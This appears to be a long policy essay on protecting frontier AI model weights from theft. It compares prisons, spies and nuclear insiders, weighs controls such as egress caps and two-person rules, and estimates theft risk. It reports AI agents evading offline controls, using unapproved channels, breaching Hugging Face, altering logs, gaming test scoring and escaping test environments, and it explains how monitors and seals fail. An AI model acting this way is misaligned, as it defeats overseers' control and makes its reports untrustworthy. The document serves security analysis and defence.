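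Finally, a company can seal a machine in ways that would be intolerable for a person, since a server doesn't need visitors, exercise or trips to court. But a company that sells access to a model can't simply disconnect it, because customers expect it to be available online at all hours. It could isolate a model used only for internal research much more thoroughly. Sealing also works only if people keep it up, and the NSA, for example, left server racks unlocked.

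### Why it may be harder

Attackers seeking model weights can be much richer than prison smugglers. On RAND's scale, an intelligence agency has up to $10 million for a routine operation, enough to pay Texas guards for 10,000 packages. RAND also cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and puts North Korea's annual spending at roughly $400 million to $800 million. Once a state has paid to develop a way into widely used software, it can reuse it to attack another company for much less, so estimates based on the full cost of an operation will make companies look safer than they are.

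Remote attackers also take fewer risks. Someone who throws a parcel over a prison fence may be arrested there. A hacker working for a foreign government can fail many times without leaving home, and may learn something useful from each failure. Prison records contain nothing quite like this, although drones have made smuggling a little more like it.

Silent copying weakens the comparison with escapes the most. A headcount shows that an escaped prisoner is missing, but the original weights stay in place after a theft, and nobody can recapture the copies. A company therefore has to stop the theft while it is under way, and its chance of doing so depends on how quickly it notices unusual activity.

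### When the guarded thing acts

Phones and chips can't help the smuggler, but prisoners make plans, and some AI models now act on their own over long periods. Chris Said's *The El Chapo model of AI containment* (2023) compares such a model to gang leaders who kept running their organisations from prison. Lucky Luciano controlled New York's harbour, and Vincent Basciano ordered killings. Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo, led his cartel through intermediaries and bribed enough prison staff to escape.

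Said argues that a model could likewise use bribes and threats to get outsiders to act for it. In his view, AI companies guard their models less strictly than the Mexican prison guarded Guzmán. The prison let him talk to only a few outsiders and kept him off the internet, while a model may talk to anyone and search the web. There was also only one Guzmán, whereas anyone can copy a model whose weights are public.

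These cases show that prisoners can keep their influence outside, but not how often they do. Said picked famous exceptions, and most prisoners command nobody. Gang leaders also enter prison with money, loyal followers and a reputation for violence, all of which a model would have to acquire. Still, the comparison makes contraband more relevant to weights. A smuggled phone matters partly because it lets a prisoner give orders outside, and an unauthorised internet connection could let a model do the same.

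OpenAI's models got onto the internet in 2026 while the company was testing how well several of them could attack software, with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around controls meant to keep them offline, communicated through unapproved channels, and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

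*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found in about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents (separate running copies, each with its own task) used an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on their test, most often by learning how the scoring program worked. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people, though they did alter some activity logs. The investigators didn't assess how far the intrusion reached or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the information on both comes from the companies themselves.

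OpenAI doesn't list model weights among the things the agents took from Hugging Face, and the agents' stated aims had nothing to do with copying themselves. In prison terms, they were after contraband and weren't trying to escape. But like insiders, they used access they had for legitimate work to reach things they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI (2026) had already announced in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

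OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and the alert that led to the full investigation came 54 days later, on 19 July. One team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July didn't realise its significance. Hugging Face recognised an attack more quickly. It announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an AI agent, without knowing whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

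These dates allow a rough test of the egress limit. At one megabyte per second, an uninterrupted connection could carry:

54 days × 86,400 seconds × 1 megabyte ≈ 4.7 terabytes

That is more than two copies of a two-terabyte model. OpenAI's repairs interrupted the access in early July, but the agents regained it on 8 July. In the 11 days between then and the alert, they could have taken 0.95 terabytes, just under half a copy. A limit that delays a theft by 23 days therefore helps only if somebody recognises the theft within that time.

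*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) also mentions another OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Nobody has published the number of evaluations in which this could have happened, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with those for prison escapes or staff smuggling.

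A company has some advantages over a prison. It can stop a model at once and read its written reasoning, which no prison governor can do with a gang leader. But the threat of prosecution doesn't deter a model, and hundreds of copies can work on the same problem day and night.

### Past rates and better attackers

A base rate is a good forecast only if attackers stay about as capable as they were when the failures were counted. In computer security, attackers are improving quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and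 no deliberately planted way in.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network with a security firm. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than that.

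The model's success rate would be lower against a well-run company. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A company guarding weights would have people and software looking for intruders, and an attacker who broke in would still have to copy two terabytes.

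Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took only 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. RAND's lowest class of attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000, could pay for five such runs if the unrestricted model were on sale. RAND wrote its scale in 2024, when a long, complicated intrusion took skilled people weeks or months. If a model can supply the skill, an attacker's budget becomes a worse guide to what the attacker can do.

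The institute has also estimated how quickly this ability grows. It measures the length of the security tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, using the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* relays a February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months. Over a year:

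Doubling every 8 months: 2<sup>12 ÷ 8</sup> ≈ 2.8 times

Doubling every 4.7 months: 2<sup>12 ÷ 4.7</sup> ≈ 5.9 times

Companies can restrict who uses their best models, but this won't limit access to the same capabilities for long if others release similar models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that models with public weights trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, by about mid-2027 anyone could run an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra at these tasks and remove the open model's safeguards. The institute cautions that its finding isn't a prediction of whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

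Martin wrote in September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable increase in cyberattacks. Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find and repair weaknesses first, but Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects attackers to gain more because they can use AI more freely. The centre now thinks cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

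An invented example shows how far a historical average could mislead. Suppose a company's annual risk of theft was 1% four years ago and has doubled every year since:

(1% + 2% + 4% + 8%) ÷ 4 = 3.75% average over the four years

8% × 2 = 16% next year

Using the average would underestimate next year's risk by a factor of more than four. The error would be smaller if defences also improved, but the records from prisons and classified systems can't show whether they will.

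## Which kinds of control held up, and what are their equivalents for weights?

If attackers are improving as quickly as the latest tests suggest, AI companies should rely most on the controls with the best record. In prisons and chipmaking, those controls were counting things too large to hide and putting barriers around them. The equivalent for weights is an egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave over the network. Anthropic has had a preliminary one since at least May 2025. But an egress limit can't stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building, and the controls against that have a weaker record.

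### Ranking the controls

Nobody has tested these controls against one another, so the order in the table is a judgement. Most of the evidence comes from the prisons, agencies and export controls described earlier. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* adds cases from nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. It reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

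| Control, best record first | Best evidence | Equivalent for weights | Adoption by AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and barriers around a large object | Two Category A escapes in 29 years | A cap on outgoing data, with a running total | Anthropic has preliminary caps |
| Fewer people with access | House investigators thought that disabling removable media for staff who didn't need it would have limited Snowden's haul | Staff use the model without being able to copy the file | Partial: Anthropic's staff need temporary permission |
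| Two-person rules | Robbers had to coerce two managers to open one bank's vault | Two people approve any access to the weights | Anthropic requires this of its employees |
| Vetting | About 0.4 known spies per million cleared people a year, though some lasted decades | Background checks and interviews | Unclear, and companies can't match government checks |
| Monitoring | Snowden's bulk copying set off no alarm | Logs of access and alerts for unusual transfers | Anthropic aims to have central records by January 2027 |
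| Searches | Manchester prison's positive drug tests hardly changed as finds rose | Searching staff for drives and memory cards | Anthropic added a goal on data centre security in October 2026 |
| Punishment | Georgia arrested a similar share of its prison staff in 2025 as in 2023 | Dismissal and prosecution | Open to any company, but of little use against hackers abroad |

Counting comes first because it has worked in very different settings. The case for giving fewer people access relies more on arithmetic. If each person with full access has a 0.01% chance of leaking the weights, the 0.5% risk calculated earlier for 50 people rises to 9.5% for 1,000. An organisation can accept this argument and still not act on it, as the NSA did when it failed to reduce its number of privileged users.

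Vetting is the hardest control to judge. Spies are rare among cleared people, but agencies detect spying poorly, and every cleared spy had passed the checks. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. With other insiders, there was nothing for vetting to find when they were hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

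Searches rank low because the items are small and the searcher has to be right every time. One maker of radiation detectors gave a security expert a test sample it was confident its machine would catch, and he carried it through undetected three times out of five. Low-ranked controls can still help. Long Lartin's rate of positive drug tests fell sharply after the prison improved several ordinary controls at about the same time.

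### How an egress limit works

A company first puts every machine that holds the weights behind a single network exit. It works out how much data has to leave in normal use, mainly the model's answers, and caps outgoing data a little above that. The cap should be in simple hardware, so that an intruder who controls the servers can't raise it. A counter totals the data that leaves over days and months, and staff cut the connection if the total looks wrong.

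The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the rate. For one terabyte:

At 10 gigabits per second: 8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 1 megabyte per second: 1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

The two-terabyte model used as an example throughout would take twice as long, 27 minutes or 23 days. To work out how much such a delay helps, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that the defender has a fixed chance of detecting the thief in each unit of time. If the chance were 10% a day, the thief would finish unnoticed with these probabilities:

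After 27 minutes: 0.9<sup>27 ÷ 1,440</sup> = 99.8%

After 23 days: 0.9<sup>23</sup> = 9%

A company can also work backwards from its slowest response. To make a two-terabyte theft last 54 days, the time OpenAI took to recognise what its agents were doing, the cap would have to be:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ (54 × 86,400 seconds) = 0.43 megabytes per second

That limit would be easy to meet for a model used only inside the company, but it is far too low for a popular public service. The service imagined in the previous section, which sends out four terabytes of answers a day, needs 46 megabytes per second. A thief who took over all that capacity could copy the model in 12 hours.

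*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests compressing the answers before they leave the data centre. A weaker model, whose theft would matter less, would help compress them and then restore the text outside. The essay describes a hundredfold reduction as plausible but very uncertain. That would cut the traffic from 46 to 0.46 megabytes per second, almost exactly the cap that OpenAI's 54 days would require.

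The essay gives a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the data centre, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence. These are one person's guesses from 2024, and a later comment under the essay is less hopeful because companies had begun to favour smaller models. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which could be uploaded in 2.3 days at one megabyte per second. But newer models do much of their reasoning in text that customers never need to receive, which reduces legitimate traffic.

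Compression and disguised traffic can also reduce the defender's margin, so the cap should be well below what the file's full size suggests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that a language model's outputs are largely predictable, which also helps the defender.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's limits on how fast data can leave its systems as preliminary and experimental. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being caught, even after breaking through other defences. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this has already improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders. The report doesn't give the permitted rate, so outsiders can't work out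 how many days a theft would take.

### Keeping the weights encrypted outside the chip

To protect weights on a stolen drive or a hijacked server, a company can encrypt them everywhere except inside the AI chip that runs the model. The process has several steps:

1. The chip uses a secret key, built in during manufacture, to prove its identity and show which software it has loaded.
2. The owner checks that proof before sending any sensitive data.
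3. The chip shuts the host computer out of part of its memory and decrypts the weights there.
4. It runs the model, and encrypts data again before the host can read it or another chip receives it.

A thief who copies the host's disk or taps the cables between chips gets only encrypted data. But the chip can't multiply encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the unencrypted weights have to be inside it while the model runs. Someone with physical access and a good laboratory could attack the chip directly.

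Current products have other gaps. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft SL5 standard, note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's main processor for some of this isolation, and that commercial guarantees exclude physical attacks. Existing designs also don't prevent an intruder from combining individually harmless operations into one that leaks data. Encryption doesn't protect against the people who manage the keys or decide which software to trust. Chipmakers have to design these features into their chips years ahead, so a company can't buy them in an emergency.

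Sealing the machines makes a physical attack harder. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and may respond by erasing their secrets. Because electronics give off radio signals that a skilled attacker can read, they also require metal-shielded racks that weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. *Text compression can help secure model weights* considers an extreme case in which soldiers seize a data centre. If opening a machine destroys its chip and the egress limit still holds, the owner gains some time to get the machines back.

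A seal that only records tampering is much weaker. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in commercial and government use, some with sophisticated fibre optics. Testers defeated all 120 without the usual inspections revealing it, taking about five minutes on average and using materials from hardware shops. Even a perfect enclosure would not stop a remote intruder or an authorised technician who has a reason to open it.

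A strict egress limit makes it impractical to ban removable drives completely, even though a ban would close the route that Manning and Snowden used. Under the draft standard, any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on an encrypted drive, so staff will sometimes have good reasons to carry whole models out of a secure room. The company then has to protect the keys separately, count the drives and keep a short list of people who may handle them, though the NSA couldn't produce a reliable list of that kind.

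### Asking two people

An Anthropic employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically. These controls make a single stolen account much less useful.

The arithmetic is encouraging if insiders act independently. Suppose 50 employees can open the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance in a given year of being willing to steal them:

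One person is enough: 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> = 4.9%

Two people are needed: (50 × 49 ÷ 2) × 0.001<sup>2</sup> = 1,225 × 0.000001 = 0.12%

The two-person rule probably cuts the risk by less than the factor of 40 it appears to, because insiders recruit one another and outsiders can put pressure on two people at once. About 10% of the insider crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite were conspiracies. If the rule stopped every lone insider and no conspiracies, it would reduce crimes of that sort by a factor of ten, which would still be a very good result for a fairly cheap control.

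Coercion is harder to plan for. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers who were both needed to open a vault, and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Background checks and good pay don't protect against that kind of threat.

A second approver may also agree without looking closely, particularly if requests come in every day. The rule covers only employees who request access, and the servers that run the model use the weights constantly without needing approval. An intruder who takes over one of those servers may never trigger the approval process, so the company still needs the egress limit and the encryption.

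### What the SL5 standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues combine most of these controls in a draft for companies that face the most capable states. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security managers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft says this doesn't mean they endorse it.

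The draft puts all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, it confines the weights to "weight enclaves", each in a single building. The enclaves run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much can leave an enclave, even to other parts of the secure network. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one supplier's mistake doesn't expose the traffic.

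The rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have airlock-style double doors, alarms and normally no windows, and staff can't bring in wireless devices. Two people with the highest company clearance must be present at all times, and someone with that clearance must help approve any operation on the weights. The company rescreens its staff every 13 to 18 months, and rescreens those with the greatest access most often.

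Some important parts are missing or unresolved:

- The draft sets no figure for the egress cap, because the right one depends on the model's size and the threat.
- It admits that private vetting has inherent limits and that companies may need the government's help.
- A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the draft asks whether that would provide meaningful assurance. The CIA's hacked network had passed its accreditation too.
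- It treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider, but leaves controls specific to them for a later version.

### What it would cost in productivity

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much their requirements would disrupt work, but the requirements suggest which work would be affected. Researchers could no longer write and run code interactively next to the weights, which is how many of them explore a new model. They would have to test and sign each program first. Outside data would be held in a separate area for screening, though Thiergart and colleagues concede in their draft that nobody can yet screen it reliably against sophisticated attackers.

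Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the company has to keep exchanging parameter updates between them. If an update for a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, sending it at one megabyte per second takes 23 days. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying a day's updates between buildings on drives, but they call the idea speculative.

The largest cost may be lost sales. The secure network has no publicly accessible parts, so a company couldn't sell direct access to a model kept there. The draft answers that models capable of automating AI research will earn more from internal use than from customers. If that is wrong, or takes longer than expected, few companies will want to switch SL5 on. Thiergart herself doubted in 2025 whether companies could keep serving models at all at that level. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) also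 said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of government secrecy would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

Anthropic has started to measure how much extreme security slows its work. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), it planned to finish the first phase of a small trial, simulating its main work under extreme security, by 15 May. It later moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could do more immediate security work. In May, Anthropic (2026) said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much they slowed work down, and it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It gave little attention to the accompanying physical security, and it hasn't published the measured slowdown.

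A public cost figure would help other companies and governments decide whether to adopt SL5. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals, calls for US agencies and industry to run a small pilot to test the feasibility and cost of advanced security. Without such a test, claims that SL5 is affordable or too expensive are mostly guesses.

### What the companies have committed to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and lists the security of weights as an element their policies have in common. A policy shows what a company intends, not whether its controls work. Anthropic's more detailed account allows a comparison with the draft standard:

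| | SL5 draft | Anthropic's published measures and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Criminals, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted state hacking |
| Outside connections | None | Prototype isolated environments, with plans to run models in some soon |
| Egress limit | A hardware cap that makes copying the weights infeasible in any useful time | Preliminary caps |
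| Two-person rule | For operations on weights and for presence in secure rooms | For employees' access to weights |
| Software | Only tested and signed code near the weights | Approved programs on staff devices, and extra review of sensitive code |
| Buildings | Shielded rooms that follow government rules | Layered office security, and a newer goal for its data centres |

The first row explains much of the rest. Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded nation-state attackers, sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so the company's controls might fully meet that standard and still fail against the attackers who most concern RAND. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls and had 5.2% of its employees working in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% it had expected to need.

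Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, moved many of its plans into a separate roadmap. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the roadmap contains public goals and no commitments. For example, Anthropic was able to change the deadline for the security trial, although it announced the change openly and met the new date. One current goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes progress harder for outsiders to judge.

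Outside assessments put the leading companies well below SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, where an egress limit at the data centre would not protect them. More recently, *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the companies' security as roughly SL3, which fits the disputed Financial Times report in the first section. One critic argues in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that the company probably falls short even of its own standard.

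These estimates are informed opinions, not test results, but all of them put SL5 a long way off. Anthropic thinks its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target for SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that, on the current path, companies will probably reach automated AI research before SL5.

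### Why controls decay

A company that installed every control in the draft would still have to keep them working. Bunn and Sagan explain how controls break down at sites whose managers knew the stakes. They deliberately collected failures, so their study can't show how often this happens.

Some controls fail because staff make exceptions for convenience. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff had to pass an American radiation detector and a less sensitive Russian one on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. Work on medical isotopes next door set off the American detector every Thursday, so staff switched it off, and everyone inside knew that Thursday was the best day for a theft. An egress limit has the same weakness if engineers lift it for every urgent transfer. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, but it hasn't published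 how many exceptions and bypasses it has.

People tend to make exceptions to rules that slow them down, and some of those rules should be removed. Bunn and Sagan quote one expert's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. They recommend removing those rules, because staff who ignore a silly rule get used to ignoring sensible ones. The same reasoning supports measuring how much SL5 would reduce productivity before imposing it.

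Guards also stop responding to warnings. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut their way to a building at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stored enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several sensors, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work.

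Monitoring weights could easily produce the same fatigue. Suppose a system checks a million events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year

If there is one real theft attempt that year, staff will see 36,500 false alarms and one true one. Anthropic plans to have AI models analyse its records for suspicious behaviour by people and by other models. This could help staff handle the volume of alarms if somebody acts on the results more promptly than OpenAI did with its agents.

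Colleagues are often the first to notice an insider but often stay silent. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had already caused a supervisor or co-worker concern. Bunn and Sagan describe how officers gave positive reviews to Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who openly defended suicide bombing, rather than go to the trouble of reporting him. He transferred to Fort Hood, where he killed 13 people in 2009.

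Trusting the people who run the controls is especially risky. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in the database of guarded sites. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's records for his name to see whether anyone suspected him. The engineers who maintain an egress limit know how it works and when it's off, so a company should require two people to change the limit, as well as to access the weights file.

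Tests can reveal this decay only if the people being tested can't prepare for them. Years before the break-in at Y-12, the contractor guarding the site received top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for repelling mock attacks. Investigators later found that managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Some guards had also disabled the sensors on their laser-tag equipment so that hits on them wouldn't register.

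## What failure rate should be expected for frontier weights?

A leading AI company with roughly today's defences might have a 5% chance of losing a complete copy of its best model's weights in any one year. That is a middle guess, and defensible assumptions give anything from under 1% to about 45%. The range is wide mainly because outsiders don't know how often states try to steal the full weights or how many employees would help them. The inputs are set out below, so readers can change them and recalculate.

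### The formula

Thieves have several routes to the weights. For each route, λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the average number of attempts a year, and q is the chance that one attempt beats every layer of defence and ends with a full copy outside the company. Their product, λq, is the expected number of thefts a year by that route. The symbol Σ means adding up the products for all the routes:

yearly risk = 1 − e<sup>−Σλq</sup>

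As in the earlier Poisson calculations, the chance of a year without a theft is e<sup>−Σλq</sup>, so the yearly risk of at least one theft is 1 − e<sup>−Σλq</sup>. When the expected number of thefts per year, Σλq, is small, the risk is almost equal to it. For example, 0.02 expected thefts give a risk of 1.98%. One expected theft gives a risk of only 63%, because some years would have two or more thefts and others none.

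Ten attempts that each have a 1% chance of success add as much to the expected number of successes as one attempt with a 10% chance. A company's clean record can therefore put an upper bound on λq, the rate of attempts times the chance that each succeeds, but it can't show whether attackers rarely try or usually fail.

### Insiders

For insiders, λ is the number of people with access multiplied by the chance that any one of them becomes willing to steal in a given year. This table shows the expected number of newly willing insiders a year, before any control has had a chance to stop them:

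| Chance per person per year | Where the figure comes from | 2,000 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 per million | Known spies among Americans with clearances | 0.0007 | 0.000007 |
| 10 per million | An illustration, close to the low end of the rate of reported leaks | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 100 per million | Sella Nevo's example of 99.99% confidence in each employee | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 1%, or 10,000 per million | Smuggling by Georgia's prison staff, rounded up from 0.9% | 20 | 0.2 |

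If 10 in every million people with access are willing to steal the weights in a given year, a company that gives 2,000 people access has a 2% chance each year of having at least one willing thief. If the rate is 1%, the company should expect about 20 each year. Cutting access to 20 people reduces the annual chance of having at least one to 0.02% at the lower rate and 18% at the higher rate (1 − e<sup>−0.2</sup>).

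The hundredfold cut in access works best against people who volunteer rather than being recruited. A foreign intelligence service that plans to approach 20 employees can do so whether 20 or 2,000 have access, so a shorter list might not reduce the number of recruits. But it would let the company vet and watch each person much more closely.

The smuggling rate is 25,000 times the spying rate (9,000 ÷ 0.36). Part of the gap probably exists because smuggling is easier to detect. A search can turn up a phone in an officer's lunch bag, while some spies went undetected for decades. Opportunity explains more of the gap. A prison officer meets eager buyers on every shift, can earn a month's pay from a few packages and may see little harm in it. Most people with clearances never meet a foreign agent and handle nothing an agent would pay much for. Georgia also seems to have more staff smuggling than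 most states.

The spying rate is the better starting point for an employee who acts from conviction or whom a foreign service has to find and recruit. It needs a large upward adjustment for a company that such services badly want to penetrate. The smuggling rate is closer to how often employees might accept a criminal gang's cash for a small favour, such as plugging in a device or lending a badge. But q would be much lower for this kind of help, because the gang would still have to copy two terabytes.

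A published estimate for AI companies falls between the two. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about very rapid AI progress, assumed that 0.5% of the leading American company's privileged employees were compromised in 2024 and that the share would rise to 1%, or 20 of 2,000, by December 2026. Dean chose 0.5% to match the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project.

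Those percentages measure how many people are compromised at one time, whereas the spying rate counts new spies each year. If a compromised employee stays in place for five years on average, the conversion is:

1% ÷ 5 years = 0.2% a year, or 2,000 per million

That is still more than 5,000 times the known spying rate. The Manhattan Project is a reasonable comparison for a small group working on something a rival state wants more than almost anything else. But it is a single case, and it is famous partly because spies got in. Dean's compromised employees also leak know-how, and many people who would describe a training method to a contact would not or could not take the weights.

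### Intrusions

Outside attackers differ so much that one value of q can't cover them all. The figures in this table are assumptions for a company at about SL3. An attempt is an operation meant to copy the whole file, so the many break-ins aimed at emails or customer records don't count.

| Attacker | Attempts a year (λ) | Chance of success (q) | λq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
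| States, in a routine operation | 0.2 | 10% | 0.02 |
| States, in a top-priority operation | 0.05 | 30% | 0.015 |
| Total | | | 0.04 |

States could attempt a theft far more often than once every five years. RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies alone carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The assumed numbers are low because a state has many other targets, and because distillation, as the NSA, CISA and FBI describe it, already gives Chinese companies some of what a theft would.

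That second reason may be weakening. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company expects theft to become more tempting as it closes off legitimate ways to extract a model's abilities. Anthropic also expects its defences to become harder to maintain because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and because attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences.

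The chance of success is much higher for states than for criminals because SL3 doesn't cover states. Anthropic's protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, and the company says no frontier developer can yet stop them. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports a harsher view from Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies and told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Faisal notes that the newspaper's own rating, at or just below SL3, came from two people familiar with the matter.

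None of this establishes whether q is 10% or 30%. In its report, Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights but withholds the caveats on six, and an outsider would need those caveats to make a better guess at q.

### Accidents

For accidental leaks, λ is the number of serious security lapses per year, and q is the chance that any one lapse ends with an outsider having the weights.

Anthropic's report describes two such lapses. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it. In the other lapse, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological requests were off for all of the roughly 50,000 people who rated the models' answers through outside vendors.

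Neither lapse exposed the weights. If a company has two a year of this seriousness, and about one in 330 lets somebody copy the weights:

2 × 0.003 = 0.006 expected thefts a year

The failure rate of one in 330 is a guess. It should be much higher for a company that gives copies of its weights to outside hosts, which is how LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

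Engineers often estimate q by multiplying the failure rates of the layers. If two layers each miss 10% of attempts and fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a single cause can defeat both layers, such as a stolen administrator account that controls both, or a manager who suspends several checks to get an urgent job done.

Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause. Then the two fail together in 0.1 × 10% = 1% of attempts for that reason alone, and each has another 9% of failures of its own:

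0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0181, or about 1.8%

The risk nearly doubles, and further layers barely help. The prisoner in the earlier example faced four independent barriers that each stopped 90% of attempts, and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out. With the same shared cause running through all four:

0.01 + 0.09<sup>4</sup> = 0.0101, or about 1 in 100

Adding a fifth or sixth barrier would leave the chance at about 1 in 100. A defender in this position gains more from removing the shared cause, for example by putting different people in charge of different barriers. If shared causes accounted for only 1% of failures, the chance would be about 1 in 900.

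Anthropic's 11-month lapse was a shared failure of this type. The setting that turned off the biological filters also turned off the logging of what they would have caught, so there were no records to reveal the problem. In another incident, rud.is reports, outdated instructions caused an AI agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and the company's monitoring didn't cover those agents either. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many other jobs.

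### Adding up the routes

The middle column below uses the values already given, with 500 people who have access and a 0.01% chance per year that each becomes a malicious insider. The other two columns show the results if most of the assumptions are better or worse at the same time. Each entry is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

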